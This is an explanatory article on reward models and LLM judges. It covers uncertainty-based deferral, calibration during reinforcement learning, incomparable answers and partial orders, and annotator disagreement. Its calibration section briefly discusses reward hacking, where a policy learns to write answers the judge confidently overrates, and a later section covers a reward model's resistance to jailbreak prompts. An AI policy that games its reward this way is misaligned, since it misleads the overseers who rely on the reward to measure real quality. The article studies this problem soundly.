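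For each pair of replies, the model outputs a margin and an uncertainty value, which is close to 1 for pairs like those in its training data and higher for unfamiliar ones. Suppose it puts the reply recommending Python ahead of the JavaScript reply by 1, the Scratch reply by 2 and the reply that asks a question by 1.5, for an average advantage of 1.5. The first two pairs have an uncertainty of 1.1, below the developer's threshold of 1.3, so their margins stand. The third has an uncertainty of 1.4 because few replies in the training data asked a question. That is above the threshold, so the pair goes to the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1.

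DeepSeek-R1 can pick either reply or call a tie. A win counts as a large fixed margin, say 3, and a tie counts as 0. This margin is averaged with the other two, which are 1 and 2 in Python's favor. If DeepSeek-R1 picks the question, Python's average advantage drops to (1 + 2 − 3) / 3 = 0. It would be 1 with a tie and 2 with a win for Python.

A small margin doesn't trigger a call to the stronger judge. If the reward model scores Python and JavaScript about equally and the pair is familiar, the model's verdict stands. The researchers reason that a stronger judge can make up for missing training data but not for noise in people's preferences.

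On RM-Bench, sending the reward model's most uncertain pairs to DeepSeek-R1 improved accuracy more than sending the same number of random pairs. The reward model alone judged 68.0% of pairs correctly. Sending the most uncertain 44.1% raised this to 81.9%, compared with 77.1% for random pairs. DeepSeek-R1 scored 88.1% when it judged every pair. The uncertain pairs also took longer to judge, 3,007 seconds in total compared with 2,615 for the random pairs. Interpolating between the random results suggests that, for equal time, choosing pairs by uncertainty leads by about 3.4 points rather than 4.8.

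The benefit for the trained policy is less certain. On Arena-Hard, the policy scored 29.8 when the reward model handed on the roughly 18% of pairs it was uncertain about, 28.5 when about as many pairs were handed on at random, and 28.1 when none were. A run with fewer pairs handed on at random scored 26.5, below the run with none, so variation between runs may be as large as the gain.

### Thinking again when unsure

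The second judge can also be the same model, reasoning at greater length. In *CAMEL*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model that first outputs A or B as a single token. If the log-probabilities of A and B differ by less than 5, the model writes out a comparison of the two answers and gives a final verdict. A gap of 5 means odds of about 148 to 1, so the model reconsiders any verdict with a probability below 99.3%. A threshold this high makes sense only because such probabilities are usually overconfident.

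A model that reconsiders its first verdict may just repeat it. To prevent this, the researchers used every training pair twice, once with A as the given first verdict and once with B, and rewarded only the final verdict. The model could earn the reward in both cases only by changing the verdict in one of them.

| Model | RewardBench | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First verdict only | 90.5% | 74.8% | 65.2% | 76.8% |
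| Reconsiders when unsure | 92.4% | 81.9% | 69.1% | 81.1% |
| Always reconsiders | 92.8% | 84.2% | 71.6% | 82.9% |

CAMEL reconsiders its first verdict only when unsure, which achieved about 70% of the possible gain while generating less text. The remaining 30% shows that some confident first verdicts were also wrong. The gap between two log-probabilities can't distinguish not knowing which response is better from judging them equally good, so the model also spends time reconsidering pairs with no difference to find. After reconsidering, it must still pick A or B.

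### Does confidence stay reliable during training?

The cost rule works only if the judge is calibrated, meaning that when its confidence is 80%, for example, it is right about 80% of the time. The guarantees require only that new cases resemble the calibration set, but reinforcement learning puts that condition at risk too, because the policy's answers change during training.

In two experiments, switching to answers from new chatbots did little harm to the guarantee, but harder comparisons broke it. Jung and colleagues calibrated their chain on answers from one group of chatbots and tested it on answers from another. It still reached the 85% target in 91.0% of runs, though coverage fell to 55.4%. Badshah and colleagues calibrated SCOPE's thresholds on RewardBench and tested them on harder comparisons from MT-Bench and a chatbot arena. The error rate rose to between 15% and 20%, above the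 10% limit.

A policy in training is a harder case, because it may learn to write answers that the judge confidently overrates. Abstention and uncertainty penalties both fail on such answers because the judge isn't uncertain about them.

*Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026) measures what happens to a judge's calibration during reinforcement learning. The judge, with about 27 billion parameters, reads a mathematics problem and one answer and outputs the probability that the answer is correct. Agnihotri and Kapoor adjusted these probabilities with two parameters, fitted to 1,024 labeled answers from other models, and then left the judge unchanged. The probability served as the reward, so the judge never abstained. They trained the policy, Qwen3-1.7B, for 100 steps with a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

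Over the 25,600 answers the policy wrote during training, the judge's confidence differed from its accuracy by 0.074 on average. The difference was 0.141 for a second judge, which was built on the same language model but used its ordinary next-token probabilities. Throughout training, the first judge's average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy, whereas reward hacking would have pushed the reward above that accuracy.

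Two controls help explain the effect on the policy. One uses random rewards to measure how much the policy improves from training alone, because earlier work found that Qwen models can improve even with such rewards. The other uses rewards from the answer key to measure how much the policy would improve with a perfect judge.

| Reward | Accuracy on MATH500 |
|---|---|
| No training | 72.2% |
| Random | 72.8% |
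| Judge using next-token probabilities | 75.5% |
| Calibrated judge | 76.8% |
| Answer key | 76.9% |

The calibrated judge did as well as the answer key without access to it. It is less clear that better calibration was the cause, because the calibrated judge's 1.3-point lead over the other judge is within the margin of error (−0.5 to +3.1).

The judge was less well calibrated on the 1,758 problems that the policy had mostly failed, where abstention would matter most. When the policy trained only on these problems, the judge gave the policy's answers an average probability of 0.28 of being correct, but only 17% were. The policy then reached 74.1% on MATH500, compared with 75.3% when trained with the answer key, although this difference could be due to chance. In a separate test on programming problems, only 74% of the answers to which the judge gave a probability above 0.9 were correct. The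 cost rule with c = 0.1 would have accepted all of these answers.

Refitting the two parameters on 100 newly labeled programs reduced the calibration error on code from 0.142 to 0.090. Agnihotri and Kapoor propose refitting on hard mathematics problems too but haven't tried it. They ran each training setup only once and only on mathematics, with a judge that their company built and that is far larger than the policy. Because mathematical answers are either right or wrong, the results don't show whether confidence about people's preferences would stay calibrated.

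### When there is no better judge

Without a stronger judge, further evidence or human labels, an abstention leaves the comparison undecided. On JudgeBench, a set of hard comparisons in areas such as reasoning and code, the two judges tested with SCOPE decided 2.3% and 11.4% of cases at a limit of 10%. On NQ-Open, Qwen3-8B would have left 93% of answers undecided without web search, even at a limit of 20%.

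The verdicts that a judge withholds are often better than chance. In the SCOPE experiments on MT-Bench, Qwen2.5-7B was right on 73.8% of all pairs. With a 10% limit, it gave a verdict on 24.6% of them and was right on 90.3% of those. It must therefore have been right on about 68% of the pairs on which it abstained:

(0.738 − 0.246 × 0.903) / 0.754 ≈ 0.68.

Discarding these pairs loses information about three quarters of the data. This loss is the best argument for forced choice when nobody else can judge, provided that the judge's mistakes are random. If the mistakes favour long answers, the 32% of pairs it gets wrong train the policy to write long answers, and discarding the pairs may be better.

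Abstention can also shift the remaining data toward easy comparisons. Suppose half of a developer's pairs are like those in RewardBench and half are like the harder ones in JudgeBench. Qwen2.5-14B, with a threshold calibrated on each benchmark, would give verdicts on 89.2% of the RewardBench-like pairs and 11.4% of the JudgeBench-like pairs. The hard pairs would fall from 50% of the data to 11%, so the policy would get the least feedback on hard questions. The effect of the undecided pairs on the policy depends on whether training skips them or counts them as ties.

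If the judge's confidence is well calibrated, a developer can instead keep every verdict and train on its probability. A pair at 68% then influences training much less than a pair at 95%, similar to the mathematics experiment, where every answer was scored. Abstention is more useful than this when someone else can judge the case, or when the judge's confidence is accurate enough to identify doubtful pairs but not accurate enough to use as a probability.

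## Incomparability: partial orders in place of a single score

Passing a comparison to a stronger judge helps only if one answer is better than the other, so even an expert can't rank the Python and JavaScript answers if they are incomparable. Scores can't represent incomparable answers either, because two scores are either equal or one is higher. A partial order can, because it ranks some pairs of answers and leaves others unranked. Before using one, a developer needs a reason to think that some answers really are incomparable, and not just too hard for the judge to tell apart.

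### The small-improvement argument

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* recounts Joseph Raz's example of a choice between a successful career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better. They don't seem equally good either, because then a slightly better legal career would be better than the musical one, and that seems wrong.

Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, states the argument in general form. Suppose that A is neither better nor worse than B, and that A+, a slightly improved A, is still not better than B. Then A and B are not equally good, because anything better than one of two equals is better than the other.

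One objection is that one career may be better and we just don't know which. Chang replies with an example about taste. Someone who has tried a cup of coffee and a cup of tea knows everything relevant to which tastes better to them. They may prefer neither, even when the tea is made slightly more fragrant, and ignorance doesn't seem to explain this. The reply is weaker where people have no special authority over the answer. Chang describes a hiring committee that studies two philosophers' work at length and concludes that neither shows more talent, but a thorough committee can still be wrong.

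A second version of the argument doesn't rely on particular judgements. A large enough raise in the lawyer's salary makes the legal career better than the other, and a large enough cut makes it worse. Chang finds it plausible that a single dollar can't take a career from worse to better, so at some salary in between, the legal career must be neither better nor worse. If the careers were equal at that salary, 50 cents more would make the legal career better and 50 cents less would make it worse, so a single dollar would take it from worse to better, which the premise rules out.

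This resembles the puzzle about how many hairs a man must lose to be bald, and some philosophers, including John Broome, conclude that "better" is vague in the same way as "bald". They hold that one of the ordinary relations holds between the careers, but it is indeterminate which. Chang rejects this, and also denies that such careers cannot be compared, arguing that they stand in a fourth relation, "on a par". The dispute matters less for training a reward model, since incomparability and parity both rule out a winner and equal scores.

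### Judges who miss small differences

The psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed a simpler explanation in 1956. In what he called a semiorder, every option has an ordinary score, but the judge notices a difference between two scores only if it exceeds a fixed threshold. The Rao–Kupper model is a noisy version of this.

Let A score 0, B 0.6 and A+ 1.2, with a threshold of 1. The judge sees that A+ beats A, because the gap is 1.2. The other two gaps are 0.6, so the judge calls A level with B and B level with A+. These are exactly the verdicts in the small-improvement argument, yet A+ is better than B and B is better than A. (Luce knew both sides of the matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that in 1958 Luce published an early version of the small-improvement argument, for preferences, and credited it to Howard Raiffa.)

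Chang accepts that people miss differences as small as a grain of sugar but points out that coffee and tea taste very different. A developer who sees only verdicts can't check how the answers struck the judge. A second improved answer provides a test. Suppose A+ beats A and B+ beats B, but A+ is level with B and B+ is level with A. Write u for the score and t for the threshold:

1. The two wins require u(A+) − u(A) > t and u(B+) − u(B) > t. Added together, they give u(A+) + u(B+) − u(A) − u(B) > 2t.
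2. The two level pairs require u(A+) − u(B) ≤ t and u(B+) − u(A) ≤ t. Added together, they give u(A+) + u(B+) − u(A) − u(B) ≤ 2t.
3. The same quantity cannot be both above 2t and at most 2t, so no single score with a fixed threshold fits.

Scott and Suppes showed in 1958 that, for a finite set of options, only one other pattern rules out such a score. In that pattern, one option beats a second, the second beats a third, and a fourth is level with all three.

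For the beginner's question, the test takes four comparisons: each answer with a helpful link against the same answer without it, and each improved answer against the other original. Real verdicts are noisy, so a developer would need to repeat the comparisons. Giving each answer its own interval of possible scores, as *RewardUQ* does, wouldn't explain the pattern either. Each improved answer beats its own original, so the bottom of A+'s interval would have to lie above the top of A's, and the bottom of B+'s above the top of B's. Neither improved answer beats the other original, so the top of A's interval would have to be at least as high as the bottom of B+'s, and the top of B's at least as high as the bottom of A+'s. These conditions can't all hold, because together they would put the bottom of A+'s interval above itself.

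But the test doesn't rule out ignorance. Errors shared by two scores cancel in the difference between them, and two versions of one answer share nearly all their errors. If each score has a standard deviation of 1 and the errors for A and A+ have a correlation of 0.999, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of only 0.04, compared with 1.41 for A+ and B if those errors are independent. An improvement worth 0.2 is therefore clear when the judge compares A+ with A but too small to detect when it compares either with B, even though every answer has a true score. To separate ignorance from incomparability, the developer has to give the judge more information and see whether it can then pick a winner.

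### Several scores for each answer

One way to learn from incomparable pairs is to give each answer several scores. In *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) let a person say that A is better, B is better, the two are equal, or the two are incomparable. They use "incomparable" for conflicts between objectives, such as speed and safety in driving, and treat missing information separately.

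They also cite behavioural evidence for the extra verdict. People put off a decision more often when the options conflict, and in a 2022 study, people who could defer made more consistent choices than people who had to choose. The second finding is weaker than it looks, because people who skip hard cases will be more consistent on the rest even if being able to defer doesn't improve their judgement.

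Their model extends the Bradley–Terry model. Suppose that readability and quick results each get a score, and let A's lead over B be one number per dimension. Each verdict then has a strength:

- A is better: half the sum of the leads
- B is better: minus half the sum of the leads
- equal: α
- incomparable: β + γ × √(sum of squared deviations of the leads from their mean)

The probability of a verdict is proportional to e raised to its strength. With one dimension and no incomparable verdicts, this formula reduces to Davidson's model of ties. The table uses the values from the paper's experiment, α = 1, β = 0 and γ = 0.5. Python leads by 4 on readability and trails by 4 on quick results, and the improvement adds 2 to both.

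| Comparison | Leads | First is better | Second is better | Equal | Incomparable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two identical answers | 0, 0 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.48 | 0.17 |
| Python and JavaScript | 4, −4 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.78 |
| Improved Python and Python | 2, 2 | 0.66 | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| Improved Python and JavaScript | 6, −2 | 0.27 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.62 |

The most probable verdicts reproduce the small-improvement pattern. The model allows some trade-offs. With these values, an answer that leads by 10 on one dimension is more likely to win than to be judged incomparable if it trails by no more than about 1.7 on the other.

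The extra dimensions make training harder. A verdict of "incomparable" fits leads of (4, −4) and (−4, 4) equally well, but fits the midpoint (0, 0) badly. The loss therefore has two separate minima, and training may settle in the wrong one. Drago and colleagues prove that the loss is non-convex for every model that behaves correctly in extreme cases. Their error bound for such a wrong solution includes a term that grows with the share of incomparable verdicts and doesn't shrink with more data.

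The verdicts do not fully determine the scores. With two dimensions, they determine the scores except that the dimensions can be swapped and the conflict between them rescaled. With three or more, infinitely many sets of scores fit equally well, although the sum over all dimensions is always determined. With four or more, no value of γ guarantees both that strong conflicts count as incomparable and that an answer ahead on every dimension is more likely to win than to count as incomparable.

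The developer must also choose the number of dimensions in advance. Finding the smallest number that fits a given partial order is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. Even deciding whether three dimensions are enough is NP-complete.

The only experiment is a simulation on a five-by-five grid, with 5,000 comparisons in each of ten runs. A synthetic expert generated the verdicts from the same formula that the researchers then fitted. With two objectives, reaching a target cell and staying in the top row, they recovered the target reward almost exactly and the top-row reward up to a constant shift. When they added a third objective, avoiding obstacles, part of the obstacle penalty appeared in the other two recovered rewards, as the theory predicts. The experiment used no language model or human judgements.

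### Adding up the compatible rankings

A developer can also keep one score per answer and train only on the comparisons that are known. *Policy Optimization with Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (Yamashita, Taniguchi et al., 2026) does this for tasks with several automatic checks, such as the tests for a computer program. One program beats another if it passes every test the other passes and at least one more, a relation called Pareto dominance. If each passes a test that the other fails, they stay unranked.

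In their example, program 1 passes the first two of three tests, program 2 passes only the third and program 3 passes only the first. The one known comparison is that program 1 beats program 3. Three complete rankings are compatible with it: 1-2-3, 1-3-2 and 2-1-3. The Plackett–Luce model builds a ranking from the top, picking each next program with a probability proportional to its strength, e^score. Suppose the strengths are 2, 3 and 1:

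- 1-2-3 has probability 2/6 × 3/4 = 0.25
- 1-3-2 has probability 2/6 × 1/4 = 0.08
- 2-1-3 has probability 3/6 × 2/3 = 0.33

The sum is 0.67, or 2/(2 + 1), which is the Bradley–Terry probability that program 1 beats program 3. It doesn't depend on program 2's strength, so training on this group pushes program 2's score neither up nor down. The loss is the negative logarithm of the sum. As in DPO, each score is the implicit reward, so training changes the policy directly.

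A reward for passing every test would give all three programs 0, so GRPO would learn nothing from this group. A reward for the share of tests passed would give them 2/3, 1/3 and 1/3, making GRPO's advantages 1.41, −0.71 and −0.71. This would discourage program 2, although it is the only one that passes the third test. Calling both unranked pairs ties would be no better, since programs 1 and 3 would both equal program 2 and therefore each other, even though program 1 ranks above program 3.

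When several comparisons are known, the method models them jointly. If program 1 beat both others, the likelihood would be the probability that it comes first, 2/6 = 0.33. Multiplying the two pairwise probabilities would instead give 0.27. Eight answers have 40,320 possible rankings, but the method computes the sum from subsets of answers without listing the rankings. In the coding experiments, this computation added less than 0.1% to training time.

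They first trained a small policy to write a program that prints "Fizz" for multiples of one number, "Buzz" for multiples of another and "FizzBuzz" for multiples of both, with 60 inputs as tests. For each of three pairs of numbers, the partial-order method reached a 90% chance of a fully correct program in all five runs, after about 100,000 sampled programs. GRPO with the all-tests reward did not reach that level in any run within 512,000 samples. GRPO with the pass-rate reward reached it in three of the five runs for two of the pairs and in one run for the third. For the numbers 3 and 11, the pass-rate policy at one point passed 98% of tests on average but had only a 0.03% chance of handling 33, the input that required "FizzBuzz".

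The next table shows the share of MBPP programming problems for which trained Qwen3 models passed every test, averaged over three runs.

| Training | 0.6 billion parameters | 4 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0% | 62.4% |
| GRPO, pass-rate reward | 42.5% | 66.6% |
| DPO on all Pareto pairs | 39.7% | 66.3% |
| Partial-order likelihood, programs ranked by pass rate | 42.0% | 67.4% |
| Partial-order likelihood, Pareto dominance | 44.7% | 67.9% |

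The last two rows are the most relevant to incomparability. A program that dominates another always has the higher pass rate, so the pass-rate ranking includes every Pareto comparison and others besides. With the same loss, these extra comparisons made the smaller model worse. For the larger model, the half-point difference is well within the variation between runs. On tasks with several instructions to follow at once, the partial-order method also beat DPO on the same Pareto pairs only slightly, scoring 61.3% against 61.0% on one benchmark.

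Yamashita and colleagues acknowledge that a group in which no answer dominates another provides no training signal. Such groups become more likely as the number of criteria grows. If each answer has an independent 50% chance of passing each check, one of two answers dominates the other 59% of the time with three checks, 11% with ten and 0.6% with 20. Real checks overlap, so the true rates should be higher, but a developer who splits "helpful" into 20 criteria may find that almost no answer dominates another. The method suits tasks where the agreed goal is to pass every check. The beginner's question has no such goal, and people would have to judge each criterion.

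### Whether LLM judges notice incomparable pairs

An LLM judge could label pairs as incomparable only if it recognized them as such. In *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026) gave each of four models a person's preferences and asked questions whose answers sometimes didn't follow from those preferences. The models were from 2025, so newer ones may do better.

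In one task, models received a person's ranking of 50 items and had to predict which of two bundles that person would prefer. If neither bundle is at least as good item by item, the ranking doesn't settle the question. With complete rankings and no ties, GPT-5.2 acknowledged this in 17% of cases, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and gpt-oss-120b never did. The models almost always chose the bundle with the single highest-ranked item, even when that item was all it contained and the other bundle had 20, and they rarely mentioned that this was an assumption. When one bundle was clearly better, all four were right every time.

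A second task came closer to a partial order of answers. The model received 150 of a person's pairwise preferences among 100 items and had to determine whether the person preferred one item to another. The right answer was "yes" if a chain of preferences linked the two items and "undetermined" if none did.

| Model | Unlinked pairs recognized | Pairs linked by a long chain ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|
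| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 17% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 100% | 23% |

Hosseini and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 and gpt-oss-120b, which look excellent in the first column, stopped searching early and labeled most pairs incomparable.

Adding the option "not enough information to decide" raised recognition of unlinked pairs to 100% for all four models. It also lowered Claude's accuracy on linked pairs from 100% to 33%, while Gemini's stayed at 100%. Letting the models write code didn't help with the bundles, because they wrote the same assumption into the program.

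These tasks test whether a model can detect that stated preferences don't settle a question. This depends on logic and missing information, so a model could do well on them without detecting that readable code and quick results are hard to weigh against each other. Still, a judge that ranks bundles by their best item, without flagging that the preferences don't settle the order, may well rank answers by their most striking feature.

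### The policy has to answer anyway

A defender of forced choice can accept all of this and still object that the beginner will get some answer. If the policy recommends Python 70% of the time, it has in effect traded quick results for readability, even if the reward model left the answers unranked. A finite set of answers always has a complete ranking that respects every known comparison, so the defender could argue for training on one.

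The premise is right. When Yamashita and colleagues trained a small model on mathematics problems with added instructions, without its reasoning mode, the partial-order method produced a policy that followed all the instructions in 81% of cases and solved 27% of the problems. GRPO with the all-tests reward produced 56% and 31%. Nobody had specified a trade-off, but the two policies made different ones. (With reasoning switched on, the partial-order policy did better on both counts.)

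That doesn't mean the reward model should make the trade-off, because choosing an answer doesn't require believing that it is best. The economist Amartya Sen distinguished optimizing, which means choosing something at least as good as every alternative, from maximizing, which means choosing something that no alternative beats. Choosing either answer to the beginner counts as maximizing. A complete ranking also has a drawback in training, because it teaches the policy to avoid answers that nothing has beaten, as the pass-rate rows show.

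A known weakness of maximizing is that a series of swaps can lead to a worse answer even though each swap looks permissible by itself. Someone may swap the improved Python answer for the JavaScript answer, since neither is better, and then swap that for the original Python answer for the same reason. A training method that compares only one pair at a time could drift in this way, but one that compares the whole group would detect that the improved answer beats the original.

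If the reward model leaves a pair unranked, something else must determine which answer is favored. With several scores per answer, a developer can set the weights later or let users set them. With the partial-order likelihood, the relative odds of two unranked answers stay roughly as they were in the starting policy, apart from side effects of other updates. Those odds reflect what was common in the earlier training data, so if it contained more Python tutorials than JavaScript ones, the beginner will mostly hear about Python.

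## Disagreement between people and pluralistic preferences

Two answers may tie overall even when everyone has a clear favourite. Suppose two groups of 100 beginners rate the Python and JavaScript answers out of 10, and both answers average 5 in each group. In the first group, everyone rates both answers 5. In the second, 50 future data analysts rate Python 10 and JavaScript 0, and 50 future web designers do the reverse.

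| Group | Average rating of each answer | People who rate the Python answer 0 | Average if everyone gets their favourite |
|---|---|---|---|
| All indifferent | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Evenly split | 5 | 50 | 10 |

A tie label suits the indifferent group, because it makes no difference which answer anyone gets. For the split group, the same label is correct on average, but it doesn't show that each answer is useless to half the users, or that finding out who wants which answer would double the average rating.

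Research on pluralistic alignment aims to build models that serve people with different values and tastes. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) distinguishes three kinds. An "Overton" model presents the range of reasonable answers, so it would describe both languages to the beginner. A steerable model can adopt a particular perspective, such as the web designer's. A distributional model gives answers in the same proportions as the population, so it would recommend each language half the time. Training a steerable model requires data on who preferred which answer, which a tie label discards.

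### How often annotators disagree, and about what

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined the individual labels behind two datasets. In MultiPref, four annotators compared each of 10,000 pairs of answers. In HelpSteer2, three to five annotators rated both answers in each of 12,000 pairs. They included the HelpSteer2 pairs that the published dataset leaves out because of high disagreement. They counted a pair as contested if annotators favoured different answers, unless all the preferences were slight. By this definition, 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs were contested. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, each answer had at least one annotator who found it significantly better.

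The researchers then read samples of contested pairs and assigned one or more causes to each. The most common were:

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Layout | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |
| Taste, for example in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |

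The researchers conclude that most disagreement comes from individual preferences rather than annotators' mistakes. But they inferred these causes from their own reading of the texts. Nobody showed the same pairs to the same annotators again, so we don't know how much of the disagreement would persist.

Length tops the list, which complicates the case for using ties to make a reward model ignore it. If some people want a full explanation and others want two sentences, a reward model that ignores length serves neither group.

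### Confident verdicts on contested pairs

Standard reward models often score contested pairs as if there were a clear winner. Zhang and colleagues trained one on HelpSteer2's combined ratings and measured the gap between the scores it gave the two responses in each pair. The gap averaged 1.57 where annotators agreed on a winner, 0.86 where most saw a tie, 1.22 on contested pairs and 1.34 on strongly contested ones.

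An LLM judge that could declare ties behaved similarly. The table shows how often it named a winner.

| Annotators' verdicts | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed on a winner | 73.1% | 64.6% |
| Mostly ties | 42.6% | 51.9% |
| Contested | 73.8% | 57.3% |
| Strongly contested | 76.0% | 65.0% |

The judge also favoured some types of reply over others. When annotators disagreed about whether a model should comply with a request, the judge favoured the complying answer in 68% of cases and the refusal in 18%. For unclear requests, its scores averaged 8.48 out of 10 for replies that covered several interpretations and 6.94 for replies that asked for clarification. A policy trained on these scores would learn to answer unclear requests without asking what the user meant.

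Zhang and colleagues would prefer evaluators to label contested pairs as ties. This is reasonable for a benchmark because it stops the judge from penalizing a model for taking either side. If used as training data, these ties would have the same defect as the tie label in the split group.

### Ordinary training as a voting rule

A reward model trained on many people's comparisons has to combine their preferences. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that, when there is "hidden context", a Bradley–Terry reward model ranks answers by their Borda count, which is an answer's average chance of beating the other answers. Hidden context is anything that affects a label but isn't in the reward model's input, such as who the annotator was.

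The reason lies in the loss. Training stops changing an answer's score when the win rate the model predicts for it, averaged over all opponents, equals its actual average win rate. An answer with a higher score has a higher predicted win rate, so the scores must follow the order of the actual win rates. The theorem assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of all pairs and a model that can give any answer any score. (The full proof includes a penalty on large scores, which doesn't affect the order.)

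The Borda winner can be far from the answer with the highest average rating. Suppose 60 beginners want to analyse data and 40 want to see results at once, and each picks the answer they would rate higher.

| | Python | JavaScript | Scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings by the 60 | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| Ratings by the 40 | 8 | 10 | 9 |
| Average rating | 9.2 | 5.2 | 3.6 |
| Average win rate (Borda count) | 60% | 70% | 20% |

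Python has by far the highest average rating and beats each of the other two answers 60% of the time. But JavaScript beats Scratch every time and Python 40% of the time. Its average win rate is therefore 70%, compared with Python's 60%, so the reward model scores it highest. Python would come first if the dataset contained no Scratch answers, even though Scratch is nobody's favourite.

Borda count also rewards dishonesty. If the 60 falsely ranked Scratch above JavaScript, JavaScript's win rate would fall to 40% and Python would win.

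With only two answers, Borda count is a majority vote, which ignores how much each person cares. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot advising American students on college admissions, which could mention Pell Grants, aid for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users have high incomes and rate a reply 8 without the information and 7 with it, while the other 20% rate it 0 without the information and 10 with it. Mentioning the grants raises the average rating from 6.4 to 7.6, but the reward model learns to score the reply that leaves them out 1.39 higher.

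A tie option would change nothing here, because no user is indifferent. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that anonymous comparisons can't always reveal the order of average ratings, even when indifferent people can report ties.

Borda count isn't always worse than averaging. It gives less weight to extreme ratings, so a small group with extreme preferences can't dominate the result. The two rules also produce the same ranking of answers if, roughly speaking, hidden differences between people affect all answers to the same degree.

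### Reward models that output a spread of opinions

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, in which the reward model outputs a distribution of scores for each answer. The distribution represents how the score would vary with the hidden context, for example from one person to another. In one version, the model outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation s, and predicts

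P(A preferred) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Another version gives a probability to each of several fixed scores. Unlike epistemic uncertainty, this spread needn't shrink as the data grow.

One test of the method used HH-RLHF, in which some annotators had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. The model wasn't given the criterion used for each label. When it was trained on each half of the data separately, the text of the answers explained 89% and 77% of the variation in scores. On the combined data this fell to 53%, so the method did detect that information was missing.

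They then used the spread to protect against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to draw out harmful answers. An ordinary reward model trained on both halves preferred the harmful answer for 25.1% of jailbreak prompts. The version with fixed scores preferred it for 32.1% when the researchers compared the means of the distributions, but only 13.4% when they compared the 1st percentiles. Its accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2% either way, versus 68.2% for the ordinary model.

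This cautious rule suits harmful content better than differences in taste. In the evenly split group, both answers have a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 5, so a normal distribution puts the 1st percentile of each at about −6.6. A bland reply that everyone rates 4 would rank above both, although it has a lower average and is nobody's favourite.

Zhang and colleagues extended the idea by training on every annotator's graded label and allowing the two scores to be correlated. They tested whether the model could detect strongly contested pairs. The detection score below is the probability that the model ranks a random contested pair as more contested than a random uncontested one, so guessing gives 0.5.

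| Reward model | MultiPref, accuracy | MultiPref, detection | HelpSteer2, accuracy | HelpSteer2, detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, combined labels | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| Mean and spread, original loss | 53.3% | 0.549 | 57.4% | 0.573 |
| Mean and spread, all graded labels | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
| Probabilities of the ratings 1 to 5 | – | – | 65.9% | 0.648 |

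The researchers treated a small margin from the Bradley–Terry model as a sign that a pair was contested, but this worked no better than guessing. All three distributional models detected contested pairs better. The one with the original loss was much less accurate at predicting preferences, while the other two were about as accurate as the Bradley–Terry model. Given one contested and one uncontested pair, even the best detector would misidentify which was contested about a third of the time. That may be accurate enough to pick out pairs for more annotation, but not to decide automatically which pairs to leave unranked.

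Comparisons don't determine how much people differ about an answer's quality. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, point out that doubling the mean and standard deviation of every answer's score leaves all the predicted probabilities unchanged. To fix this, they ask whether each answer exceeds a low and a high standard of quality. Suppose the standards are at 0 and 1. If 84% of people place an answer above the low standard and 50% place it above the high one, its mean is 1 and its standard deviation is 1. If the shares are 69% and 50%, the mean is still 1 but the standard deviation is 2.

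One version of the method, using a 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained on MultiPref, scored 80.4% on RewardBench, compared with 73.2% for the same model trained without the extra labels. On PPE-P, another preference benchmark, it scored 58.2%, slightly below the 59.3% of a Bradley–Terry model trained on the annotators' split votes. The extra labels came from an LLM judge rather than a range of people, so the gain may reflect the judge's ability to assess quality, and the learned spread may not measure human disagreement.

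### Leaving answers unordered when too many people object

Kadekodi, Mctavish and Ustun (2025), in *Selective Preference Aggregation*, let the developer decide how much disagreement to override. Their method sorts items into tiers and ranks one item above another only if they are in different tiers. The dissent parameter τ, which must be below 0.5, limits the share of people whom any such ranking may contradict. At τ = 0, the ranking contains only unanimous preferences. The algorithm has four steps:

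1. For each ordered pair of items, count the people who find the first at least as good as the second.
2. Draw an arrow from the first to the second if the count exceeds τ times the number of people. Ranking the second above the first would then contradict too many of them.
3. Put items in the same tier if arrows lead from each to the other, directly or through other items.
4. Order the tiers in the direction of the remaining arrows.

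In the example with 60 and 40 beginners, the method ranks Python above JavaScript and JavaScript above Scratch at τ = 0.4, since no more than 40 people object to any of these rankings. At τ = 0.3, 40 objections are too many, so arrows run both ways between Python and each of the other two, which puts all three answers in one tier.

The single tier loses the information that all 100 people prefer JavaScript to Scratch. A general partial order could keep that preference and leave only Python unranked. Tiers also can't distinguish the two groups from the start of this section. The method counts indifference as dissent, so it puts the two answers in the same tier whether all 100 people are indifferent or they split evenly.

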